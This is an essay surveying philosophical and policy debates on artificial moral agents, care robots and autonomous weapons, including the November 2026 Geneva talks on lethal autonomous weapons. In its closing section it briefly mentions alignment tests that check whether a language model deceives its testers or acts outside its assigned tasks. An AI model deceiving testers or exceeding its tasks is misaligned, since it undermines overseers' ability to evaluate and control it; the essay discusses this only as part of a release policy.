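- Something inside the agent, its internal state, causes the outward behavior.
- The behavior has an effect.
- The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

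Johnson thinks computers can meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states. In her example, John and Jack each have a gun at hand and share the same beliefs and desires about Mary, who may be about to do something terrible. Only John forms an intention to act, and he shoots. Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom. A neural network may also be unpredictable, but she says nobody can know whether this is like human freedom.

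Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, and philosophers who think human choices have causes like everything else will not accept it as the dividing line. But her practical conclusion, that people should evaluate the designer, the machine and the user together, does not depend on it. A landmine that kills a child years after a war is not a moral agent, but it is not morally neutral either, because people designed it and put it there. On this view, people can still use Nao, but when it reports a patient, the Andersons and the doctor who entered the figures share in the action.

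*A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021) draws on Aristotle's distinction between *poiesis*, or making something, and *praxis*, or acting. Winning at chess is a goal outside the player, who can play brilliantly and be a terrible person. In ethics, the goal is to be a good person, which may require giving up everything else, as Socrates gave up his life. A machine can find the means to a goal people have set but cannot choose the goal. Sison and Redín therefore call a cash machine reliable rather than implicitly honest. They regard an explicit ethical agent as a machine following an algorithm that happens to express ethical rules.

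Sison and Redín add that such machines work in only one domain, whereas moral agency covers the whole of life. That point is largely out of date, because language models can discuss almost any moral problem. The point about goals still stands, but it concerns the machine's nature rather than its performance. A rule can protect patients even if a machine's following it is not *praxis*. Sison and Redín want people to use practical wisdom in deciding where to design and use AI, which is similar to Formosa and Ryan's advice to judge each use in its context.

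Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that ethical problems are personal in a way that scientific problems are not. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father's organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, follows its advice, and sleeps well that night.

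Sparrow expects readers to find Adam shallow. Nobody would think this of a man who used an app to work out his mortgage payments or took a mechanic's advice about his car. Anyone competent could calculate the payments for that man, but the decision about Adam's father is Adam's own, and so is any remorse. Sparrow adds that moral advice gets much of its weight from the adviser's life. The same words can be profound when they come from someone wise and banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no life that could give its advice this weight, and Sparrow struggles to imagine a machine feeling remorse.

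Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story so that an AI called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam cannot decide and time is running out, so he asks Hal which choice would best fit his own values and his father's. He accepts that he alone is responsible for the outcome. Gogoshin expects readers to find nothing wrong with this. The revised case shows that a machine can be a useful adviser, but not that Hal has values of its own, because Hal mainly predicts Adam's. Gogoshin also suggests that people usually do wrong through weakness or selfishness, not ignorance, and that a machine might follow its own advice more reliably than people follow theirs.

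Sparrow's argument is strongest against people who want a machine to make a decision for them, and weaker against a reminder system. He accepts that people can design machines whose choices have better consequences and show more respect, but he concludes that the designers and users do all the ethics and remain responsible for what the machine does. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use AI where the stakes are high enough.

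### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied a similar thought to weapons in their 2015 paper *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a state whose people mostly belong to that group invades his country, he joins the army and kills as many enemy soldiers as he can. He always obeys the laws of war, but something is wrong with sending him to fight.

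An autonomous weapon would not hate anyone, but it would not act for moral reasons either, much like a soldier who is indifferent to human life and happens to follow the rules. Purves and his co-authors conclude that its decisions would be morally deficient in at least one respect, even if they matched or improved on those of human soldiers. Arkin's governor cannot fix this by choosing targets more accurately, because the objection applies even if it chooses the right ones.

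Semler would answer that a nonconscious agent could act for moral reasons if it believed an action was right and wanted to do what was right. Some future machine might meet those conditions, but Arkin's governor has no such desire.

Johnson's account offers a better reply for present weapons. If the weapon is not an agent, it has no reasons of its own, good or bad, any more than an artillery shell does. The reasons that matter are those of the people who built it and sent it out, who may be trying to defend civilians from an invasion. A critic therefore has trouble using both arguments at once, because comparing a machine with the racist soldier makes less sense the less it is like an agent.

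The critic can still say that a person should consider each killing, and that nobody does so when a machine selects the target. But if the weapons killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, many people would think the saved lives mattered more than the machine's lack of a motive. Arkin's simulations did not establish whether any weapon can achieve this.

The dignity argument is the same objection made on behalf of the victim. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2013 that letting machines decide to kill would further dehumanize war and remove a moment in which a person might deliberate. Others say that a person killed by an algorithm dies as a data point. On this view, the wrong lies in how the target dies, so it remains even if the target is lawful.

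Opponents of the dignity argument reply that war offers little dignity. A gunner firing at a map reference does not think about each soldier under the shells, and a frightened conscript may shoot without thinking at all. Defenders of the argument must either accept that much of ordinary warfare also violates dignity or explain why a machine's calculation is worse than a gunner's ignorance. They could answer that the machine singles out an individual, which the shell does not. That answer has some force against a weapon that identifies people by their faces or behavior, but less against one that attacks radar stations. Amanda Sharkey, who opposes autonomous weapons, has warned against relying on dignity alone.

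The argument applies less strongly outside war because a patient, unlike a dead soldier, can challenge a robot's decision. She might find it demeaning that the robot uses a calculation to decide when to tell her doctor about her, but she can complain to a nurse, and the doctor can change the figures.

### What the halting problem proves

Some critics go further and argue that ethics is beyond computation. They rely on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to a proof that no program can do this correctly in every case. If some program *A* could, a programmer could write a second program, *A′*, that takes any program *B* and uses *A* to find out whether *B* stops when run on its own code. *A′* then loops forever if *B* would stop, and stops if *B* would not. When *A′* is run on its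 own code, it must therefore loop if it stops and stop if it loops. This is a contradiction, so *A* cannot exist.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) turns this into a moral problem. A reformed villain has written software for a railway switch. The software may contain a hidden instruction that would one day send a train into a group of workers. A robot guard has the full source code and must release her if the software is harmless or detain her if it is not. The robot therefore has all the information that determines the right answer.

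No program can find the right answer for every possible piece of switch software, even if the engineer truthfully promises that her software finishes within *c* · *n* + *c* steps, where *n* is the length of its input and *c* is a fixed number. For any program *B* and input *y*, she could write software that runs *B* on *y* for *n* steps and reaches the hidden instruction only if *B* has stopped by then. Some input will trigger the instruction if and only if *B* eventually stops. A robot that could always detect the danger could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

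The proof is correct, but it depends on inputs of unlimited length. If the switch accepts at most *N* bits, the number of possible inputs is:

2⁰ + 2¹ + … + 2ᴺ = 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 1

The software finishes on every one of these inputs, so in principle a program could try them all and get the right answer. For *N* = 1,000 the number of inputs has 302 digits, so nobody could do this in practice. The obstacle is now a shortage of time, which engineers can get around by writing software in a form that is easier to check. Englert and colleagues recommend that makers of AI systems supply a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. The developers of Ethan did something similar when they verified how it chooses among plans.

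Englert and colleagues do not say whether a human guard would do better. They also accept that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial. Their more practical worry is that a government could misuse the theorem to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable error.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, makes the much stronger claim that machines that learn their ethics from examples cannot be moral agents, because nobody can guarantee that they will always reach a decision. In his example, a drone is about to strike enemy aircraft when civilians gather around them. Its program starts to reassess the strike but may never finish, and meanwhile the drone continues its attack. Because of the halting problem, no separate "Moral Checking Machine" could determine in advance whether the program will finish. He says a human operator would always decide.

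The theorem does not support this, because it rules out only a checker that works for every program. Engineers can still prove that a particular program stops. Arkin's governor works through finite lists of rules, weapons and release positions, so its designers can ensure it finishes. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, and developers can limit the length of a language model's answer. It is therefore relatively easy to guarantee that the learning systems that worry Passamonti will produce an answer, though the answer may be bad.

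A timer would also solve the drone's problem, since the drone could abort if the program had not decided within two seconds. The drone strikes only because the example makes striking the default. In Arkin's design, by contrast, the weapons stay locked until the governor permits a shot.

Passamonti also does not prove that people always decide in time, and some freeze in an emergency. If human thought is a kind of computation, the theorem applies to people too, and he would need a separate argument to show that it is not. Winfield's rescue robot is a real machine that took too long to act, but each of its half-second calculations finished. The delay occurred because the answer kept changing from one calculation to the next.

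A more modest claim is that no set of rules can capture ethics. Véliz imagines a machine whose programmers use tears as a sign of suffering and program it never to make anyone cry. It would not vaccinate children. The programmers could add an exception, but another unforeseen case would soon arise. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also doubt that rules can capture moral judgment. The governor's rule has this weakness, since it protects a cemetery and not the funeral. Semler replies that the problem is how people program machines, which need not follow a rulebook. A system that learns from cases might handle the vaccination correctly, but it would be harder for its makers to check.

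### Whose ethics to install

A machine that could apply any ethical theory would still need somebody to choose one, and neither philosophers nor the public agree on which. The Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare, from people in 233 countries and territories. Most people preferred to save more lives. The preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

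This disagreement makes it harder to argue that machines would reason better than people. Supporters point out that a machine has no temper or selfish interest and can consider more facts in less time. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that nobody can call its reasoning better without a standard for judging it. They are right about contested questions. But a judge who decides the same case differently before and after lunch is reasoning badly by almost any theory, and a machine could avoid that inconsistency.

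Researchers can test whether machines avoid such faults. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared four language models with 285 Americans on a set of moral dilemmas. The models preferred inaction to action more strongly than the people did. In a further study, most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a machine is consistent just because it has no feelings.

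The Andersons respond to disagreement by limiting their machines to cases on which ethicists agree and leaving the rest to people. This is a good answer for medication reminders, because ethicists who disagree about why autonomy matters can still agree that a robot should not report a patient for skipping one vitamin. But a consensus can be wrong, as Sparrow illustrates by pointing out that most people once accepted slavery. The Andersons rely on ethicists rather than a popular vote, but ethicists have also been wrong. A machine with a fixed principle would preserve the error until somebody corrected it, so the hospital would need a way to revise the principle.

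Ryan Tonkens raised a further difficulty in *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009). He argues that designers need an ethical theory that permits them to build the machine, and that Kant's does not. For Kant, a moral agent freely follows a law that its own reason recognizes, and nobody may treat such an agent merely as a means. A robot that cannot disobey is not a Kantian agent, because it isn't free. If designers do make a free and rational robot, they have created it to serve their own purposes, which Kant's ethics forbids.

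The argument works against building a full ethical agent and selling it as a servant. But a program can use a Kantian test, for example by rejecting any action that involves deceiving a patient, without being a Kantian agent, so the argument does not apply to it.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, would avoid the problem by keeping robots as tools. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that people own robots and determine their goals, so calling robots persons only helps makers and owners escape responsibility. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), she argues that a society chooses whether its machines will be moral agents or beings to which it owes duties. She thinks it should not build either kind, though it perhaps could, and that people are obliged not to make a machine to which they would have obligations.

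Unlike Véliz's argument, Bryson's does not depend on machine agency being impossible, so it would hold even if Semler is right. It is also compatible with much of what machine ethicists have built. A tool can contain a check on its own actions, as a power drill can contain a clutch, and Nao could keep its three duties as long as nobody treated it as the doctor's colleague. But her proposal depends on designers choosing not to build robots that seem to deserve loyalty, and a company might profit from selling such robots.

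### What the public accepts

Many people share the philosophers' doubts. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in which people read about machines or humans making moral decisions. Across six of them, participants objected to machines making these decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even in the two studies where the decisions turned out well. The aversion was linked to the belief that machines can neither fully think nor fully feel.

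In the other three studies, the researchers tried to reduce the aversion by limiting the machine to giving advice, or by describing it as more able to feel or more expert. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to overcome. This suggests that a hospital would meet less resistance if Nao advised a nurse than if it decided for itself. The findings do not show that the participants were right about machines. Their answers depended on how much of a mind they thought the machine had, and a designer can change that impression with a face and a voice.

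People react differently when they don't know where the advice came from. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion, Gray and two colleagues, 501 Americans rated explanations of moral judgments and preferred those of an early GPT model to those written by other Americans. In the second part of the study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in *The New York Times*. They rated the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

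In four studies, also published in 2025, Simon Myers and Jim Everett told 2,604 participants whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Participants trusted the AI adviser less. They particularly distrusted advisers, human or AI, who recommended sacrificing some people for the greater good, and they expected AI to give that sort of advice. Even participants who agreed with the AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than they would with a human.

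The two sets of results are compatible, since people can admire a piece of advice and still distrust a machine as its source. Neither shows whether the model made a moral judgment, because raters saw only the finished text, which a zombie could also have written. Sparrow would compare that text to the tea towel. The ratings do not measure correctness either, since the questions in "The Ethicist" have no agreed answers and fluent writing may have raised some of the scores.

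What people say about trust also doesn't always match what they do. In a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl, 767 Americans read advice from ChatGPT before judging whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Participants' judgments shifted toward the advice they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it, and most of them said it had not influenced them.

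## Moratorium, ban or conditional use: who must prove what

A hospital manager could accept every objection so far and still buy the care robot, reasoning that a flawed robot is better than a ward with too few nurses. A critic who wants to stop the sale must also show why doubts about ethical-control systems justify a rule against selling or using them. Supporters and opponents of such rules disagree mostly about who must prove what, and what should happen until it is proved.

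### From weak reasons to a moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins collect the reasons that machine ethicists have given for building artificial moral agents and reject each one. They conclude that the people who want to build these machines now bear the burden of proof. They call for a halt to sales of robots that supposedly reason about ethics until those people find better reasons, though academics could continue their research. The halt, they argue, would protect buyers, other people who encounter the robots, and society at large.

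Machine ethicists have argued that moral robots would win the public's trust as well as prevent harm and misuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what the public should trust. If it is the algorithm, its makers must open it to inspection. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct. If it is the development process, the industry needs standards and certificates like those behind the Fairtrade label. None of these measures requires a robot that reasons about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that people accept many things they should not, such as phone apps that track them, so the public's trust would not show that a robot deserved it.

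They also think that two of the reasons for building moral robots conflict. Machine ethicists want moral robots because nobody can predict what a complex robot will do, yet they also expect people to trust them. A supporter could answer that an ethics module makes an unpredictable robot predictable in the ways that matter. Ethan, the verified program that chooses among an aircraft's emergency plans, does this to some extent.

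### Whether a product needs a good reason

Even if all the reasons for building ethical-control systems into robots fail, a moratorium does not follow automatically. Shops sell many things that nobody could justify philosophically. Governments usually restrict products because they do harm, not because the arguments for buying them are bad.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention three harms: the misleading use of the word "moral", users' loss of freedom and moral deskilling. A 2020 commentary in the same journal concludes that such harms do not justify a moratorium.

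On deception, the commentary compares AMAs with self-help books. Some readers probably stake their happiness on naive advice, but that is no reason to ban the books, and if sellers mislead buyers, governments have milder remedies. On freedom, it returns to the woman whose car won't start because she has been drinking, and finds it far from obvious that anyone should ban ignition locks. On moral skill, it suggests that the machines most likely to count as better reasoners than people would be those that can state their reasons. People would still have to examine and argue with those reasons, as newspaper readers already do in the comments under philosophers' articles.

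The commentary then makes a presumptive case for allowing sales, which returns the burden of proof to the critics. People should generally be free to choose their work, including making AMAs, and informed adults should be free to buy what they like. A law that protects willing buyers from their own choices is paternalistic and needs a strong justification.

The argument is convincing for an adult who buys a robot for their own home and understands what it does. It is much less convincing for the care robot, because the hospital chooses the robot and the patient has to live with it. A rule protecting the patient from the hospital's purchase would not override any choice of hers. The same is true of a child whose parents buy a robot nanny.

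The moratorium also has a loophole, since it covers robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". A company could comply by keeping the software and dropping the claim. Nao could be sold as a reminder system, which would remove the misleading word but leave the robot deciding when to report a patient to her doctor. A rule about advertising would be enough if the word is the only problem, but if the problem is the robot making that decision, the moratorium should apply to what the software does, whatever the company calls it.

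The moratorium also has no clear end. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask for better reasons but do not say how those reasons would be judged or by whom. Philosophers can dispute a reason indefinitely, so a moratorium that lasts until they are satisfied could easily become a ban.

### When neither side can prove its case

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, as there is for nearly all ethical-control systems. Suppose a regulator wants a care robot to make a serious mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 refusals of medicine. If the true rate of serious mistakes is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* refusals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough cases, all without a serious mistake, to satisfy:

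(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3/*p*

For a rate of one in 1,000, this means about 3,000 refusals in a row without a serious mistake.

Suppose the maker has tested the robot on 300 refusals and found no serious mistakes. That rules out a serious mistake rate above about one in 100, but it does not show that the robot meets the standard. With only this evidence, the robot stays in the laboratory if the maker has to prove that it is safe enough, but goes on sale if critics have to prove that it is dangerous.

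Societies set different defaults for different products. A drug company normally has to show that a new drug works and is acceptably safe before selling it, while a publisher does not have to show anything about a self-help book. The 2020 commentary treats AMAs more like books, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins treat them more like drugs. The drug comparison is the best defense of their argument. A drug with some risk and no known benefit should stay off the market, so by that standard the lack of a good reason for a product counts against it.

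A robot that decides when to report a missed dose of heart medicine seems closer to a drug, while a chatbot that discusses ethics with adults seems closer to a book. But a book cannot reply to its reader, and ChatGPT's advice shifted people's judgments even though most of them thought it had not influenced them.

### The argument from inevitability

Some machine ethicists think AMAs will be built regardless of what anyone proves. Wendell Wallach wrote that robots able to make moral decisions would become a technological necessity, and he and Colin Allen called AMAs inevitable "in a weak sense".

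Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply with a dilemma about robots in hospitals and armies. If such a robot has a moral role, somebody chose to give it that role, and the emergency-call system Corti shows that people can choose otherwise. If it has no moral role, it is like the microwave in the hospital kitchen, and machine ethicists have no reason to be interested in it.

In the joint reply, the machine ethicists take different positions on inevitability. Adam Poulsen denies that it is a reason to build AMAs, but expects health care to need them because there are too few carers. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson say they foresaw autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, and that such machines make the need for machine ethics inevitable. Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, points to cars, drones and stock-trading programs that must act before a person could consider the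 decision. He thinks "the ship has already sailed" on keeping autonomous programs away from ethical decisions.

Fabio Fossa gives the most careful version of the argument in Poulsen and colleagues. He argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, automating the task gives the machine a moral role, whether or not anyone intended this. The choice is therefore which tasks to automate. For example, a hospital that replaces a nurse's rounds with a timer has automated the judgment of when a patient's refusal becomes serious.

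But the timer does not have to reason about ethics, since a doctor can make the moral decision in advance. Somebody has to make that decision, but it is not inevitable that a machine will.

The shortage of carers that Poulsen cites is real, but hospitals could instead respond with robots that lift patients and carry linen, which would give nurses more time to talk to a patient who refuses her medicine. Poulsen would reply that this undervalues what an AMA could add. He says that even a therapy dog would be better company if it understood the residents' values, and that a robot unable to recognize loneliness may leave an elderly person without the contact she needs. This is a better argument than inevitability because it rests on a benefit that a trial could test for.

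### Learning about morality by building machines

In 1994 the computer scientist James Gips hoped that programming ethical theories would reveal their built-in assumptions and help people learn to behave more ethically. James Moor and others have made similar claims. If they are right, an artificial moral agent could be worth building even if nobody ever used it.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason about morality. Experiments suggest that emotion and irrelevant features of a situation influence moral judgment, and some philosophers also stress the role of evolution. A program that applies Kant's ethics or utilitarianism would therefore reveal little about human morality.

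This is a good reply to anyone who expects such a program to explain human psychology, but Gips's first hope was about the theories. The gun-lock proposal is a small example of what he had in mind. Its designers had to state each condition of the doctrine of double effect exactly in order to write it as software, which exposes the problem of whether a police officer's shot counts as "killing" or "stopping" the attacker. Philosophers had noticed this problem long before, but a programmer cannot leave the answer vague.

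There is less evidence for the second hope, that people will behave better. Alan Winfield's aim is more modest. He wants to find out what a machine would need to model moral behavior. He is convinced that an ethical agent must be able to represent itself and others and predict the consequences of their actions. His robots let him test simple versions of this idea.

All these benefits come from research, which the proposed moratorium would allow. Researchers might need months on a real ward to learn some things, but a hospital could host a supervised trial without anyone selling the robot.

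### Machine ethicists who could accept a halt

The joint reply is therefore less opposed to a moratorium than it might appear. The contributors agree that the scientific study of AMAs has considerable value, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not ask anyone to stop it. Winfield doubts that using AMAs in the real world is wise. Byford says that machine ethics and related fields are not yet ready to make categorical recommendations to industry. Erica Neely wants people to consider the ethical issues before a technology is fully deployed. All three could support a temporary halt on sales without changing these positions.

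The Andersons would find that harder, since they describe their work as developing and deploying ethical principles for autonomous systems. Poulsen would use AMAs in care now or soon, but with "limited moral freedom". A robot could make ethical decisions only in situations its designers had chosen beforehand.

Formosa and Ryan reject blanket arguments for and against artificial moral agents (AMAs). They respond to the challenge to provide better reasons for developing AMAs by defending seven and answering nine objections. They conclude that there is a strong case for developing AMAs responsibly and using them in certain contexts. For each machine, they want people to ask what sort of AMA it is, where it will work and for what purpose.

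Some critics argue that owning a robot with moral agency would be wrong. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car that merely counts pedestrians before swerving has no important moral status, so people can own it as they own a vacuum cleaner. They are more cautious about a humanoid robot with general moral skills but no consciousness, because mistreating it could encourage people to mistreat one another. A conscious robot with free will would deserve rights like those of a person, and it would be wrong to keep it as a slave. A single rule for all artificial moral agents would get at least one of these cases wrong.

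Judging robots case by case still requires a default rule for those nobody has judged yet. A hospital that may use any robot until someone objects will end up with very different robots from one that must get approval first.

### A moratorium or a ban on autonomous weapons

People in the weapons debate have stated more clearly what would settle it. Ronald Arkin supports a moratorium until someone establishes whether autonomous weapons can reduce civilian deaths, and would not oppose a ban if they cannot. His condition is empirical, though hard to test.

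Human Rights Watch, which helped to found the campaign against these weapons, asked for a ban before armies had fully developed them. In *Making the Case*, a report it published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in 2016, it answered 16 contentions from opponents. Five of them bear on who should have to prove what:

| Contention | Human Rights Watch's answer |
|---|---|
| It is too early for a ban, because the technology may improve | States should act before serious harm occurs, even without scientific certainty |
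| Armies could use the weapons only where they can obey the law | Once armies have the weapons, they are likely to use them more widely |
| Existing law is enough | A treaty would make the law clearer for a technology it did not foresee |
| Regulation would work better than a ban | An absolute ban leaves less room for misuse |
| A ban would hold back useful robotics | It would cover fully autonomous weapons, not autonomy in general |

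The argument that robots would be used more widely than intended is a serious problem for Arkin, who relies on narrow missions such as guarding a demilitarized zone. An army that had bought such robots would be tempted to use them in a city if it was losing soldiers there. The argument for acting early is less decisive. If Arkin is right that robots could eventually spare more civilians than soldiers do, delaying or banning them could also lead to civilian deaths.

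Some opponents of the weapons would not change their minds even then. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, objects to an algorithm making life-and-death decisions. KPBS's *U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026) quotes Hinds as saying, "That's not something that you can fix with better technology." Someone who holds this view has no reason to want a moratorium, since no test result could justify lifting it. According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Hinds also worries that a weapon may fail to recognize a soldier who is wounded or wants to surrender. Better technology might fix that problem, so this worry by itself supports only a moratorium.

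The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman have argued that a ban would not work. Weapons become more automated in small steps, so it is hard to say when one becomes autonomous. The states most likely to misuse such weapons are also the least likely to obey a treaty. They add that if automated weapons turn out to be more accurate, more people would die under a ban.

The United States made a similar case in a paper for the November 2026 treaty conference, which Actualno's *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре* summarizes. It argued that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty. It added that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can make a weapon less risky for civilians than one without them. This is plausible for a missile that corrects its course toward a target an officer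 has chosen. It is much less clear for a weapon that chooses the target, and success at correcting course does not show that a weapon can choose targets well.

Human Rights Watch now asks for less than an absolute ban. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), which it issued jointly with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, as well as weapons that target people.

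Türk's second prohibition would place the burden of proof on armies, since they would have to understand a weapon before using it. A governor with readable rules would help, but armies would also have to understand the recognition software that supplies its information. Under the prohibition on targeting people, the governor could no longer clear a robot to fire at soldiers, though it could still warn a human pilot that a shot would break the rules.

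### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from November 16 to decide whether to start negotiating such a treaty. The convention dates from 1980 and has protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so supporters of a new rule have to persuade every state, including those that make the weapons, while a state that opposes the rule can block it without having to prove anything.

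Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed beginning negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). On the first day, Russia delayed proceedings by objecting to the agenda. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favors a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, its supporters had offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft mandate was to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both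 phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The conference adopted that version on November 21. A News reports that a group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, conference president Julien Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons the laws of war can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

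About 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives nearly the same figure for the middle of the week. Other published counts range from a dozen to 163, mostly because they measure different things:

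| States | What they supported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | An October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, calling for negotiations on an instrument | A News |
| 130 | A legally binding instrument, by the campaign's count before the conference | Edwards |
| 98 | A legally binding instrument, by the middle of the conference | Stop Killer Robots |
| At least 50 | A strict timetable for agreeing on binding rules | WGCU |
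| About 12 | A one-year deadline for negotiations | Løvold |

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Sources disagree about France and Germany. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which draws on The Guardian, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. WGCU reported as the conference opened that they were among the states that wanted binding rules on a strict timetable. According to Antena 3, diplomats accused Russia of obstructing the talks in bad faith but thought the American delegates had looked for a compromise.

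Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and still wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, as A News reports.

Supporters of a treaty could now try the UN General Assembly, where one state cannot block a majority. The landmine treaty is a precedent, since frustrated governments negotiated it outside the consensus process. The United States never ratified it but, according to WGCU, gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. This counts somewhat against Anderson and Waxman's point, because a treaty may influence states that refuse to join. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers also shows that a weapon that can be built will not inevitably be used. But armies have other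 ways to disable a soldier, and may find it harder to give up weapons that react faster than any human opponent.

### Release that depends on test results

A developer can hold a product back until it passes a test, which is a middle option between a ban and free sale. For example, an AI company might set a standard for releasing a language model and then run alignment tests, which examine whether the model behaves as its developers intend. If the model deceives its testers too often or acts outside the tasks they gave it, the company does not release it.

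Under such a rule the developer has the burden of proof, and the model is not released until the developer meets it. Unlike van Wynsberghe and Robbins's moratorium, the halt depends on how a particular model behaves, so nobody has to settle whether such models should exist. But a company that sets its own standard and judges its own results could lower the standard when a delay became expensive. Someone who does not earn money from the model should decide whether the standard is high enough.

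A care robot could go through a similar process with an outside judge. Before the trial, doctors and patients' representatives would agree on what counts as a serious mistake, including a late call to the doctor and a needless report about a competent patient. The hospital would compare the robot with nurses and with a simple timer. If the timer did just as well, van Wynsberghe and Robbins would be right that nobody had given a reason to buy the robot. A hospital with ten refusals a day would need 300 days to observe 3,000 of them. If the robot kept learning during that time, the early cases would be weaker evidence about the version that went on sale.

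Weapons are much harder to test. An army could hire actors to pretend to surrender 3,000 times, but the actors would not behave like frightened soldiers under fire, or like an enemy who had studied the robot and wanted to fool it. Requiring armies to prove in advance that an autonomous weapon makes fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers do might work much like a ban for many years. But if campaigners had to prove the opposite, they might have to wait for the weapon to kill the people they want to protect.
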